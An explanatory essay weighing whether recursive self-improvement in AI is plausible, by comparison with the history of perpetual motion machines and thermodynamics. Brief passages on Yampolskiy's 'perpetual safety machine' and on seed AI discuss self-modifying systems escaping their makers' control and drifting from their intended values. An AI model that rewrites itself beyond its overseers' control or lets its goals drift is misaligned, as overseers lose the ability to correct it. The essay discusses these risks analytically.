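# Is recursive self-improvement in software plausible? The comparison with perpetual motion

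## What is recursive self-improvement, and why is it compared with perpetual motion?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system's improvements increase its ability to make further improvements. This usually means a computer program becoming more skilled at research and programming, since a program that gets better at writing programs can use that skill to improve itself. A perpetual motion machine would deliver work forever with no energy supply, or turn the heat of a single reservoir wholly into work. The laws of thermodynamics rule out both. Some critics think RSI is the same mistake applied to software, and that it seems plausible only in the way self-turning wheels once did to clever people. Others answer that biological evolution has produced improvement for billions of years without breaking any physical law.

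People on both sides often confuse whether a program can improve itself at all with whether the improvements compound. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, can improve itself without the improvements compounding. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, imagines running such a compiler on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain.

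### Good's argument and the seed AI

The idea is about as old as the digital computer. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers should write a simulated child's mind and then educate it, and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding meeting of AI research, listed self-improvement among its topics. The argument that people still quote came a decade later from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (the volume's copyright year is 1965, so both dates circulate), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned as follows:

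1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good did not spell out that the process must repeat between his second and third steps. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in a recent mathematical treatment of RSI, the better machine must itself design a better one, and so on. The word "better" is also ambiguous. A machine that beats every human engineer will produce better designs than they do, but a further assumption is needed to conclude that those designs will beat the machine itself, and go on doing so by a useful margin. The philosopher David Chalmers later named one such assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design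 the next generation. Good's argument is also conditional on having a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, and it leaves open how anyone would get one.

One possible way of getting there is called "seed AI". In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) says he invented the term, and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology. Under this original definition, the process ends if the hardware stays fixed. The later definition in *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, adds that the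 program works without human intervention and would probably start from minimal intelligence. It would therefore have to climb to the human level, whereas Good's machine starts above it.

Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to Yudkowsky in 2001 and uses it very broadly. His usage includes loops in which humans still do almost all the work and loops in which AI does everything, whether the gains explode or peter out. Yampolskiy uses the term more narrowly, for a system that gets better at getting better and in theory escapes diminishing returns. An argument that refutes RSI in Yampolskiy's sense may therefore not refute it in Ord's.

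### The physics behind the comparison

Work, in physics, is energy that one thing passes to another by pushing it through a distance. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Heat is energy that flows from a hotter body to a colder one. The first law of thermodynamics is a bookkeeping rule: no process creates or destroys energy, so whatever a machine gives out as work must come in from outside or out of the machine's own store. After one full cycle the machine is back in its starting state and its store is what it was before. Hence, for an engine that runs on heat,

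W = Q

where W is the work that comes out over the cycle and Q is the net heat that goes in. A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would need W to be above zero while Q, and every other energy input, stayed at zero.

Under the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts fit its outward state. The same energy allows vastly more arrangements when it is spread evenly than when it is concentrated in one hot spot. When a large body at absolute temperature T gives up heat Q, its entropy drops by Q/T.

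That rule makes a perpetual motion machine of the second kind impossible, even though such a machine would conserve energy. An example is a ship that draws heat from the sea and turns all of it into work at the propeller. Drawing heat Q from the sea at temperature T lowers the sea's entropy by Q/T, and nothing else gains any entropy, so the total falls. A real heat engine also needs a colder body to absorb waste heat. If the engine takes 1,000 joules from a boiler at 500 kelvin, the boiler loses 2 joules per kelvin of entropy. The surroundings must gain at least that much, which at 300 kelvin takes 600 joules of waste heat. At most 400 joules remain for work, however well the engine is built.

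An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, while an open system exchanges both. Entropy inside an open system can fall, provided that entropy outside rises by at least as much. A growing plant, for example, uses light to build highly ordered tissue from water and carbon dioxide without violating the second law of thermodynamics. Before applying either the first or the second law, one has to specify the system's boundary and what crosses it.

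### Who makes the comparison, and against what

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, made the comparison in a November 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025). He asks readers to imagine a 1925 in which the car is already transforming society, the stock market is soaring, and every major manufacturer is investing heavily to be the first to sell a car that needs no fuel. He wonders whether the billions that Mark Zuckerberg is putting into superintelligence at Meta are the modern equivalent. AI, he writes, will transform the world just as much as the car did. He specifies in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the counterpart of perpetual motion is investment in a "superintelligence singularity".

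Lawrence does not define that phrase, which usually refers to an extreme form of self-improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes it to mean that self-improving AI agents will soon surpass ordinary human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. Ord uses "singularity" for a mathematical model in which capability rises without bound before some fixed date. On either reading, Lawrence's footnote seems to leave room for more modest kinds of self-improvement. He also does not claim to have a law that would rule out a singularity. He asks how one might make an "equivalent statement" to the second law, and looks for a starting point in the known links between information and heat. A technical paper he posted the same week takes some first steps, but he says that work is still far from its goal.

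Andrew Thomas, a programmer with a physics degree, goes further and insists that he means the comparison literally. His *Mechanical Thought, Perpetual Motion and The Age of Consequences* (2026) builds on the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1929 analysed an intelligent being that measures a gas and uses what it learns to lower the gas's entropy. Szilard showed that the second law of thermodynamics still holds if the measurements produce entropy. Thomas infers that nobody can create information from nothing, just as nobody can create energy from nothing. He treats information as a conserved quantity, though he allows that the expansion of space may add to the universe's total, and he concludes that automation can keep entropy the same or increase it but never reduce it. In his view, an AI can discover a security flaw, because the information is already there, but it cannot invent.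 He is arguing against the belief, which he attributes to the AI companies, that models would create knowledge through recursive training. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in June 2025 described current AI tools as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper includes a version of the argument based on energy instead of information, in a long list of possible obstacles to RSI, most of them mathematical. The argument, which takes up one sentence of the paper, is that if intelligence is a computational resource, like time and memory, then producing more of it is impossible because it would violate the conservation of energy, as a perpetual motion device would.

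Yampolskiy's better-known remark is about controlling superintelligence. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he compares this to building a "perpetual safety machine", and calls it impossible by analogy with perpetual motion. Such a machine would guarantee that every new version of a self-modifying system is as safe as the last. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that opens with a similar remark of his, develops the analogy. A would-be perpetual motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings. A machine that keeps learning in effect keeps running, but contact with the world erodes its potential to run as its makers intended. This worry applies only to a system that keeps rewriting itself, so it is hardly evidence that such a system is impossible.

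The comparison is also used to dispute that a seed AI would keep its goals, while accepting that it could improve itself. In the usual account, the program preserves its original values through every rewrite because a more capable future self with the same values is the best means of realising them. It would then resemble a perpetual motion machine whose power keeps growing while its direction stays fixed. The objection is that no mechanism for preserving values works perfectly, small changes accumulate over many rewrites, and a system cannot reliably write its values into a successor more intelligent than itself. A seed AI might then lose its reason to improve, though competition between intelligent systems could still drive them to improve as their values shift.

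The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* treats it as an open question whether RSI can be proved impossible, as thermodynamics proves perpetual motion impossible. It offers evolution as a "weak existence argument" for RSI. Evolution produced humans from apes without being intelligent, so intelligence can increase, and an algorithm designed to increase it could probably do so more efficiently than evolution did. The post also argues that the famous impossibility theorems of logic and computing do not rule out RSI, but that finite hardware would make the process slow and eventually cause it to level off.

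Thorstad, a severe critic of RSI, thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but he says his reasons for doubt do not imply that a singularity is physically impossible. He argues that these reasons put the burden of proof on the hypothesis's advocates, and that the advocates have not met it.

### Three arguments inside the comparison

At least three arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI) compare it to perpetual motion. None of the sources states its premises in the form used below, so these versions are reconstructions.

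**The conservation argument** is the claim that self-improvement is impossible because a system cannot put out more than was put into it. Thomas's essay and the sentence in Yampolskiy's paper both depend on it.

1. What makes a system capable (its intelligence, or the information it holds) is a quantity that no process can create from nothing.
2. A system that improves itself receives none of this quantity from outside.
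3. An improved system would hold more of it than the original did.
4. Therefore no system can improve itself.

**The track-record argument** is the claim that repeated failures to build self-improving programs are evidence that none can be built. Sceptics compare these failures with those of inventors who spent centuries on perpetual motion and never produced a working machine. In *Self-improving AI*, the AI researcher John Storrs Hall (2007) describes a version of the argument current in his field. It calls the idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy", because for decades every learning system that researchers hoped would improve itself stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall considers this plainly true of many particular programs, but is more interested in whether it is true of all possible programs. He grants that the experimental evidence up to 2007 suggested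 it was, but finds the opposing case more compelling, chiefly because the scientific community as a whole seems to learn without any upper bound.

1. Since the 1950s researchers have tried, by many different methods, to build programs that keep improving themselves.
2. Every such program has stalled early.
3. If such a program were possible, efforts this long and this varied would probably have produced one.
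4. Therefore such a program is probably impossible.

**The unknown-law argument** is that self-improvement seems plausible only because nobody has found the law that forbids it. Lawrence's post comes closest to this argument. Lawrence is confident that the promise of superintelligence is as silly as that of perpetual motion, and looks for the principle that would show why.

1. Perpetual motion seemed plausible to competent people for as long as they did not know the laws that forbid it.
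2. RSI seems plausible to competent people now, and nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to thermodynamics.
3. The two cases are alike in the respect that matters: in both, the plausibility comes from ignorance of a law.
4. Therefore a law that forbids RSI probably exists, and RSI will stop seeming plausible once somebody finds it.

The three arguments differ in how much they rule out. The conservation argument, if it is sound, rules out even a single step of self-improvement, so the compiler that gains 20% on its first pass is a problem for it. Hall's bootstrap fallacy concerns only improvement without limit, so it is compatible with programs that improve for a while and then stall. The scope of the unknown-law argument depends on a law that has not been discovered, so nobody can specify it in advance. Lawrence's footnote suggests that he expects the law to rule out the singularity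 but allow much else.

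## Why did perpetual motion seem possible before thermodynamics?

Until about 1850, nobody could state a general law of physics that ruled out perpetual motion. People had a long list of failed machines and sound refutations of particular designs, and many suspected that the whole project was hopeless. Some very able people still thought it might work. Their arguments were often valid, but each goes wrong at an identifiable step.

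### The overbalanced wheel

In the 12th century the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II proposed attaching weights to the rim of a wheel so that its turning would keep shifting them and it would never balance. The idea reached medieval Europe through an Arabic treatise, according to *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013), a physicist's history of the most famous wheel of this kind. In the usual "overbalanced" design, the weights swing or roll outward on the way down and inward on the way up. In 1663 the Marquess of Worcester described one that was 14 feet across and carried forty 50-pound weights, each hanging a foot further from the centre on the way down than on the way up. He said he had shown it to King Charles I in the Tower of London, but he did not say that it worked.

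The argument for such a wheel is short:

1. A weight turns a wheel more strongly the further out it hangs. (Its turning effect, or torque, is the weight times its horizontal distance from the axle.)
2. On this wheel the descending weights always hang further out than the rising ones, and there are as many on one side as on the other.
3. So the descending side always wins, and the wheel never stops.

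The first step is true and the conclusion follows, so the second step must be wrong. Something has to move the weights in and out. Suppose each of Worcester's 50-pound weights goes down 7 feet from the axle and comes up 6 feet from it. On the way down it drops 14 feet and does 700 foot-pounds of work (a foot-pound is the work needed to lift one pound by one foot). On the way up it rises 12 feet, which takes 600 foot-pounds. The wheel seems to gain 100 foot-pounds per weight on every turn. But moving the weight in from 7 feet to 6 at the bottom of the wheel lifts it by a foot, and moving it out from 6 feet to 7 at the top lifts it by another foot. These two lifts take 100 foot-pounds, so the net gain is zero.

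If nobody lifts the weights, they shift only when gravity can move them, so an arm hinged to the rim flops outward only well past the top. As a result, fewer weights hang on the side with the long arms at any moment. With seven one-pound weights, three might hang 4 feet out on the descending side while four hang 3 feet out on the other. The torques are 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, or 12 pound-feet each way, so the wheel stands still.

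In 1721 John Desaguliers, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, published much the same diagnosis in *Remarks on Some Attempts Made towards a Perpetual Motion*. He argued that inventors had mistaken a special case for a general rule. On a straight lever, the weight further from the pivot does pull its side down, but only because it moves through a greater height as the lever tips. A weight's effect depends on how far it rises or falls, not on its distance from the centre as such.

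Desaguliers supported this with a lever that had two equal arms, one horizontal and the other pointing 60 degrees below the horizontal. Two pounds at the end of the horizontal arm balanced four pounds hanging from the lower one. They also balanced a single pound resting on the lower arm if an upright board forced that pound to rise vertically. The board kept the pound nearer the centre than its natural arc would have, so by the inventors' rule it should have been easier to lift. Pound for pound, it was four times harder to lift than the hanging weight, because it started to rise four times as fast. Desaguliers added that the wheel would work if something could first lift each weight to a higher starting point, but the inventors had left out the effort this would take.

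### The wrong measure of force

The wheel raises the more general question of how much lifting a moving body can do. In 1644 René Descartes held that the universe keeps a constant "quantity of motion", the sum of every body's mass times its speed, regardless of direction. Many people took mass times speed to be the "force" of a moving body. Leibniz explained why this seemed reasonable in his 1686 paper *A Short Demonstration of a Memorable Error of Descartes and Others*. In the simple machines, he noted, greater speed makes up for smaller mass. On a lever with arms of 1 foot and 4 feet, a 4-pound weight on the short arm balances a 1-pound weight on the long one. If the lever tips, the light weight moves four times as fast, so mass times speed is the same for both weights (4 × 1 = 1 × 4).

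But the two ends of a lever move for the same length of time, so their speeds are in the same ratio as the heights they cover. Mass times speed gives the right answer for a lever only because it is proportional to weight times height. For falling bodies, however, Galileo had found that the height of a fall grows with the square of the speed it produces. A fall of 4 feet produces twice the speed of a 1-foot fall, and a fall of 16 feet produces four times the speed. A body thrown upward at any of these speeds rises to the height of the corresponding fall.

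Leibniz's argument, in round numbers, is this:

1. A 4-pound body falls 1 foot. Its speed is now 1, so its quantity of motion is 4.
2. If mass times speed is the thing that never changes, the body can pass all its motion to a 1-pound body, which must then move at a speed of 4.
3. At that speed the light body climbs 16 feet.
4. By descending again through 4 of those feet, it can raise the heavy body to where it began. It still has 12 feet to fall.

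The process starts with 4 foot-pounds and ends with 16. Leibniz thought this absurd and concluded that mass times speed was the wrong measure. Under his own measure, mass times the square of speed, the heavy body has 4 × 1² = 4 units. The light body needs a speed of only 2 to carry the same amount, and it climbs 4 feet, which is just enough to lift the heavy body back to where it started. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell stated the underlying principle as an equivalence between the force needed to lift one pound through four feet and the force needed to lift four pounds through one. Descartes had used this principle himself, so the Cartesians could not consistently reject it. Leibniz wrote in the *Discourse on Metaphysics* that Descartes went wrong because he had "too much confidence in his own thoughts" (quoted in Mattey, *Leibniz's objection to Descartes's physics*).

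There were two reasonable objections. Christiaan Huygens, in a note in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XIX* (1937), complained that Descartes had derived his law from the unchanging nature of God, and that Leibniz had not shown that Descartes ever equated quantity of motion with motive force. That may be right about Descartes, but it does not answer the argument against the measure. The other objection was that no mechanism passes all of a heavy body's motion to a light one. In a perfectly elastic collision, for example, the 4-pound body keeps a speed of 0.6 and the 1-pound body leaves at 1.6. Mass times speed and mass times speed squared both total 4 before and after. The light body can climb 2.56 feet and the heavy one 0.36, which makes 4 foot-pounds. Such a collision is consistent with both measures, which helps explain why the dispute lasted for decades.

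Physics eventually kept both quantities in amended form. Mass times velocity, with opposite directions cancelling out, became momentum, and half of Leibniz's quantity became kinetic energy. Only kinetic energy measures how high a body can climb. When the chemist William Hyde Wollaston lectured to the Royal Society at the start of the 19th century, he could simply say that measuring force by the square of the velocity was inconsistent with perpetual motion.

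Leibniz's four steps are logically valid, and anyone who accepts the second has to accept perpetual motion. Choosing the wrong conserved quantity was therefore enough to make perpetual motion look possible. The conservation argument against recursive self-improvement likewise fails if it uses the wrong quantity.

### Bessler's wheel and the professor who defended it

Leibniz's argument works only for someone who already believes that perpetual motion is impossible. Willem 's Gravesande, professor of mathematics and astronomy at Leiden, accepted mass times speed as the measure of force and concluded that perpetual motion was possible. In the 1710s he imagined a body that descends 4 feet in four stages, falling 1 foot each time onto a step and transferring all its force to it. By his measure, each landing yields 1 unit of force, for a total of 4. Throwing the body back up 4 feet takes only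 twice the speed it gains in a 1-foot fall, or 2 units, which leaves 2 units to overcome friction and do useful work. If force is instead measured by the square of the speed, throwing the body back up takes all 4 units.

He also thought he had seen a working machine. Johann Bessler, a former watchmaker and healer known as Orffyreus, exhibited a series of wheels in German towns from 1712 and claimed that gravity alone turned them. In October 1715, a committee of eminent men examined one and certified it as a true perpetual motion that turned easily in either direction and was hard to stop. Jot101's *The Wheel of Orffyreus* (2014), which reprints a chapter by the naval officer and amateur scholar Rupert Gould, includes part of the certificate. Landgrave Karl, the ruler of Hesse-Kassel, then became Bessler's patron and was the only other person ever to see the inside of a wheel.

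Bessler's largest wheel, 12 feet across and 14 inches thick, stood in the Landgrave's castle with its mechanism hidden by waxed cloth. After a light push in either direction, it sped up within two or three turns to 25 or 26 turns a minute, according to *Orffyreus's Wheel*, an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry based on 's Gravesande's description. On 12 November 1717 Bessler set it going, and guards locked the room. It was still turning two weeks later, and the guards then sealed the room for another 39 days, according to Pomeroy's *The Impossible History of Perpetual Motion*. When they broke the seals, the wheel was turning rapidly. 's Gravesande inspected it in 1721 and wrote to Isaac Newton that no outside power was driving it. Bessler suspected him of trying to learn the secret without paying and smashed the machine.

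So 's Gravesande had a theory that allowed such a wheel and an observation that seemed to confirm it. He disproved the theory himself when he measured the force of falling bodies by dropping weights onto soft clay and measuring the dents. He found that the force grew with the height of the fall, and therefore with the square of the speed. In 1722 he withdrew his argument that gravity alone could drive a perpetual motion machine.

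's Gravesande still believed in the wheel. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli suggested to him that it was a "mixed" perpetual motion, in which some other active principle acted alongside gravity, and 's Gravesande came to believe that Bessler had mastered a new force of nature. This looks like the reverse of the unknown-law argument, since the undiscovered principle would permit the machine instead of forbidding it. Bernoulli had some evidence, because wind, rivers and living creatures keep moving, so something in nature must replace the motion they lose. He was right, but the replacement comes from outside them. The Sun drives the wind and the water cycle, and animals eat. Bernoulli had also designed a fountain meant to run forever on the difference in density between two liquids. Jenkins notes that such a device works only as long as an outside power keeps the mixture even.

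The observation failed too. In 1727 Bessler's maid ran away and said that she, Bessler's wife or his brother had always turned the wheels from the next room. The mining engineer Johann Borlach had already published an engraving of such an arrangement. 's Gravesande replied that he paid "little attention to what a servant can say about machines". Nobody can now establish exactly how the trick worked, but Jenkins thinks that a hollow post could have hidden a coupling to the axle, even while the bearings looked free. The locked door showed that nobody had entered the room, but the wheel could still have been driven from outside.

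Leibniz's support for Bessler is odd, given his views. He visited Bessler in 1714, recommended a test lasting several weeks, and in 1716 praised the wheel to an adviser of Peter the Great. Jenkins suspects that Leibniz needed new patrons at a low point in his career. Leibniz may also have thought, like Bernoulli, that the wheel drew on something besides gravity.

### A prohibition without a law

The first premise of the unknown-law argument, that perpetual motion seemed plausible until people knew the laws against it, is only partly true. 's Gravesande told Newton in 1721 that almost all the mathematicians were against Bessler's wheel, more than a century before anyone had a general law of energy. Some of them had already used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise to prove other things.

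In the 1580s, the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible to work out how strongly a weight pulls along a slope. He imagined a triangular block standing on its base, with one sloping side twice as long as the other. A closed loop of 14 equal spheres hung over it, with 4 on the long slope, 2 on the short one and 8 dangling below. If the 4 spheres pulled harder than the 2, the loop would slide. But once each sphere had moved one place along, the arrangement would be the same as before, so the loop would slide forever. Stevin thought this absurd and concluded that the loop stays at rest. The 8 dangling spheres pull equally on both ends, so removing them would not disturb the balance. The 4 spheres on the long slope therefore balance the 2 on the short one, which means that a weight's pull along a slope of given height is inversely proportional to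 the slope's length.

Galileo used similar reasoning to show that a body sliding without friction reaches a speed that depends only on its vertical drop. Huygens built much of his mechanics on the assumption that a system of weights cannot raise its own centre of gravity. When the mathematician de l'Hospital objected in 1690 that this was not evident enough to assume, Huygens replied that he knew nothing more certain in mechanics. According to the editorial notes in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XVIII*, he was confident because perpetual motion would be possible if the assumption were false.

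None of these people had proved the premise, and its defenders sometimes gave poor reasons for it. An early *Britannica* entry, *Perpetual Movement*, argued that when bodies act on one another the total motion may grow, but only by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the net motion in any one direction never increases. This is true of momentum, but conservation of momentum does not rule out perpetual motion. A compressed spring that pushes two carts apart gives them equal and opposite momentum, and both carts can then do work. Momentum would still balance even if the spring never needed compressing again and could supply work forever. The astronomer George Airy stressed in 1830 that Newton's laws alone do not exclude perpetual motion. One must also assume that forces depend on the positions of bodies in such a way that a round trip yields no net work, as is the case with gravity.

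Inventors noticed that there was no general proof against perpetual motion. William Kenrick, an English writer who had spent nearly 15 years on a machine of his own, complained in *A Lecture on the Perpetual Motion* (1771) that everyone believed mathematicians had demonstrated its impossibility, although none had ever published such a demonstration. He granted that Huygens, Desaguliers and others had refuted most of the particular schemes, but rightly said that they were mistaken in thinking they had ruled out perpetual motion altogether. He also saw that exhibiting a machine would not be enough, since an hour's running could not prove that it would run for a year.

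Four years later the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining such machines. The decision was prompted by a paper on squaring the circle, the problem of constructing a square equal in area to a given circle using only ruler and compass. In it, a valet of the Duke of Orléans concluded that π equals 256/81. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, shows from the archives that the vote recorded in the minutes for 3 May 1775 covers only papers on squaring the circle. The ban, however, also covered trisecting the angle and perpetual motion.

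The Academy gave four reasons for refusing to examine papers on squaring the circle. James Gregory and Newton had proved a related construction impossible. More than 70 years of experience had shown that refuting the papers never discouraged their authors. Many people believed a rumour that governments would give large rewards for a solution, and the obsession was ruining families. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the harm to families, because only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she has identified behaved unreasonably. D'Alembert's party in the Academy favoured a ban, while other members wanted to educate the authors. The Academy argued in its published notice that perpetual motion was impossible because, even without friction, a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause.

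This was a decision about how academicians should spend their time, and it rested on the same kind of evidence as the track-record argument. It turned out well, since Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle, and physicists had by then ruled out perpetual motion. But in 1775 "an effect equal to its cause" was only a maxim, because nobody could have said how much heat or electricity was equal to lifting a given weight.

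In *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du feu* (1824), the French military engineer Sadi Carnot applied the maxim to heat engines. He wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work that heat can do. Like many of his contemporaries, he thought of heat as an indestructible fluid that does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does by falling through a mill. He considered a reversible engine, which can also run backwards, using work to return heat to the hot body. Suppose this engine yields 400 joules from a certain quantity of heat, and a rival yields 450 from the same quantity between the same two temperatures. Then 400 of the rival's joules are enough to run the first engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body, which leaves 50 joules produced from nothing. Since that would be perpetual motion, Carnot concluded that no engine can do more work with the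 same heat than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures.

In a footnote, Carnot anticipated the objection that perpetual motion might be impossible by mechanical means alone but possible with heat or electricity. He answered that it is hard to conceive of heat and electricity as anything except some kind of motion of bodies, which must obey the laws of mechanics, and that every attempt so far, by any means, had failed. He also observed that Volta's battery, which some people thought ran forever, deteriorates when it does sustained work.

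### The electric motor and the price of zinc

Hope nevertheless lasted longest in electricity. In 1834 the engineer Moritz Jacobi built one of the first practical electric motors, and four years later he used a motor to drive a paddle-wheel boat on the Neva in St Petersburg. James Joule, a brewer's son from near Manchester, began building electromagnetic engines in the late 1830s. Their batteries plainly consumed zinc, so neither man was looking for perpetual motion, but Joule argued that the running cost could fall without limit.

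An electromagnet's strength is proportional to the current in its coil, so the pull between two electromagnets fed by the same current grows with the square of that current. The battery uses zinc only in proportion to the current itself. Doubling the current should therefore give four times the power for twice the zinc. In 1839 Joule wrote that he could hardly doubt that electromagnetism would replace steam, though he warned that currents generated by the magnets' own motion might prevent this.

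An engine like that would have amounted to a perpetual motion machine. Electricity can recover metallic zinc from the used battery solution, which takes a fixed amount of work per pound. If each pound of zinc yielded ever more work as the current grew, the engine could eventually drive a generator to recover its own zinc, with work left over.

The fault lies in carrying the pull between stationary magnets over to magnets in motion. Michael Faraday had found in 1831 that a magnet moving past a coil produces a voltage in it. In a running motor this back-voltage opposes the battery. With battery voltage V, back-voltage E and resistance R, the current is

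I = (V − E) / R

and the mechanical power is E × I. The motor therefore delivers an amount of work E for each unit of charge that passes. E cannot rise above V, because the current stops when the two are equal. Each unit of charge also uses up a fixed amount of zinc, so there is a ceiling on the work per pound, however strong the magnets are. For the roughly 1.9 volts of a Grove cell, the battery that Joule used, the ceiling is about 1.9 million foot-pounds per pound of zinc. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the magnets at rest, because the opposing voltage appears only when the motor turns.

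In a lecture in Manchester in 1841, Joule reported that his electric motor did 331,400 foot-pounds of work per pound of zinc consumed in the battery. The best Cornish steam engines did about 1,500,000 per pound of coal, and coal was far cheaper than zinc. Joule said he almost despaired of electromagnetism as an economical source of power. Jacobi had by then reached a similar conclusion about the opposing current.

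### How the maxim became a law

Joule wanted to know what happened to work that seemed to vanish in his machines, and he found that it turned into heat. In his best-known experiments, a falling weight turned a paddle in a tank of water, and he compared the work done by the weight with the rise in temperature. By 1850 he had found that it took about 772 foot-pounds of work to warm one pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. His experiments with friction in mercury and between iron surfaces gave results within half a per cent of that figure.

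Leibniz had guessed at something like this. He said that when two soft bodies collide and stop, their mass times speed squared, which seems to disappear, passes into the invisible motion of their parts. *Leibniz and the First Law of Thermodynamics* (2024) presents him as a key precursor of the law of energy. Jenkins remarks that nobody could test the idea at the time. Joule's number made it possible to check whether the missing motion reappeared as the right amount of heat.

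The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz supplied the general theory in 1847. He started from the old premise that no combination of natural bodies can go on producing motive force from nothing. If bodies attract or repel one another along the line between them, with forces that depend only on distance, then

½mv² + U = constant

where the first term is added up over all the bodies and U, now called potential energy, depends only on where they are. He extended the same accounting to heat, electricity and magnetism. In the first term one can recognise Leibniz's quantity, divided by two.

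The prohibition now came with a quantity, energy, and measured rates of exchange between its forms. The maxim had given sensible people a reason to distrust a new machine, but with the law they could also test one by measuring everything that crossed its boundary, converting it into the same unit, and checking that it added up. The law applies even to devices that nobody has thought of yet, and one can use it without knowing what is inside them. After Joule and Helmholtz, a covered wheel that lifted weights for seven weeks was good evidence of a hidden source of work. A law against recursive self-improvement would need a unit comparable to the foot-pound before anyone could use it to test a program in this way.

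Carnot's proof of his theorem assumed that all the heat entering an engine leaves at the cold end. Joule's experiments suggested that some of it turns into work, so the theorem needed a new proof. The ideal reversible engine from the earlier example turns 1,000 joules from the boiler into 400 of work and 600 of waste heat. Suppose a rival turns the same 1,000 joules into 450 of work and 550 of waste heat. If the rival drives the reversible engine backwards, as in Carnot's proof, the boiler gets back the 1,000 joules it supplied. The surroundings receive 550 joules and give up 600, and the 50-joule difference comes out as work. The pair is therefore a machine of the second kind, like the ship that runs on the warmth of the sea, and energy conservation does not forbid it.

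Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in 1851 saw that they needed a second prohibition. Clausius assumed that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, and Thomson assumed that no engine can do work merely by cooling the coldest thing around it. Either assumption rules out the rival engine and restores Carnot's theorem. At first the prohibition was another maxim supported by experience, and Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who sorts fast molecules from slow ones, soon gave physicists reason to doubt that it always held. Clausius also connected it to a measurable quantity, which he named entropy in 1865. At the temperatures of the earlier example, the rival engine would take 2 joules per kelvin of entropy from the boiler and give only 1.83 to the surroundings, lowering the total, so an engineer can reject it without examining its mechanism.

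## What counts as self-improvement for a digital system?

An engineer testing a perpetual motion machine has to define the machine's boundary and choose a unit of measurement, but people who argue about self-improving software often do neither. Whether a program has improved itself depends on what counts as part of the program, what "better" means, and who supplied the change, the test it passed and the resources it used. Depending on these choices, self-improvement can be anything from routine engineering to something nobody has built.

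AI companies define RSI differently. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, some count any case where AI helps make better models, while others reserve the term for AI that does this work with full autonomy. RSI in the stricter sense has not started, but John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next.

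### Where the "self" ends

For an ordinary program, self-improvement most obviously means improving its own source code. This definition fits a language model poorly, because the code mostly tells a computer how to multiply long lists of numbers, and the model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The model usually runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, prompts and memory. A model that takes actions through a scaffold and responds to the results is called an agent. An agent can rewrite its scaffold without changing its weights.

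*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing systems by the layer they change: the prompt, the stored memories and skills, the weights, or the scaffold's code. The layer affects how long an improvement lasts. A model that criticises and revises its own draft may produce a better draft, but it usually starts the next task unchanged. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from experience, calls this "task-local adaptation" and counts a gain as persistent only if the benefit survives a reset.

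The system that makes the improvements can also be separate from what it improves. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a strong language model write, run and repair control programs for a simulated two-armed robot. In all eight controlled comparisons, the model produced a better program when it started from the previous version and its test results than when it rewrote the program from scratch. But the model's own weights, prompts and tools never changed. Bai and colleagues describe the recursion as being over the artefact and not its author, so this isn't self-improvement if the model is the self.

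Self-improvement might also happen across a line of successors. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explains "recursive" with the example of asking who your parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. RSI runs the other way, with an AI that creates a better "child", which creates a child of its own. Such a line improves even if no member improves itself. Yampolskiy finds a similar difficulty in a single program that keeps editing its own code, because after enough rewrites most of the original may be gone, leaving it unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests avoiding the puzzle by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

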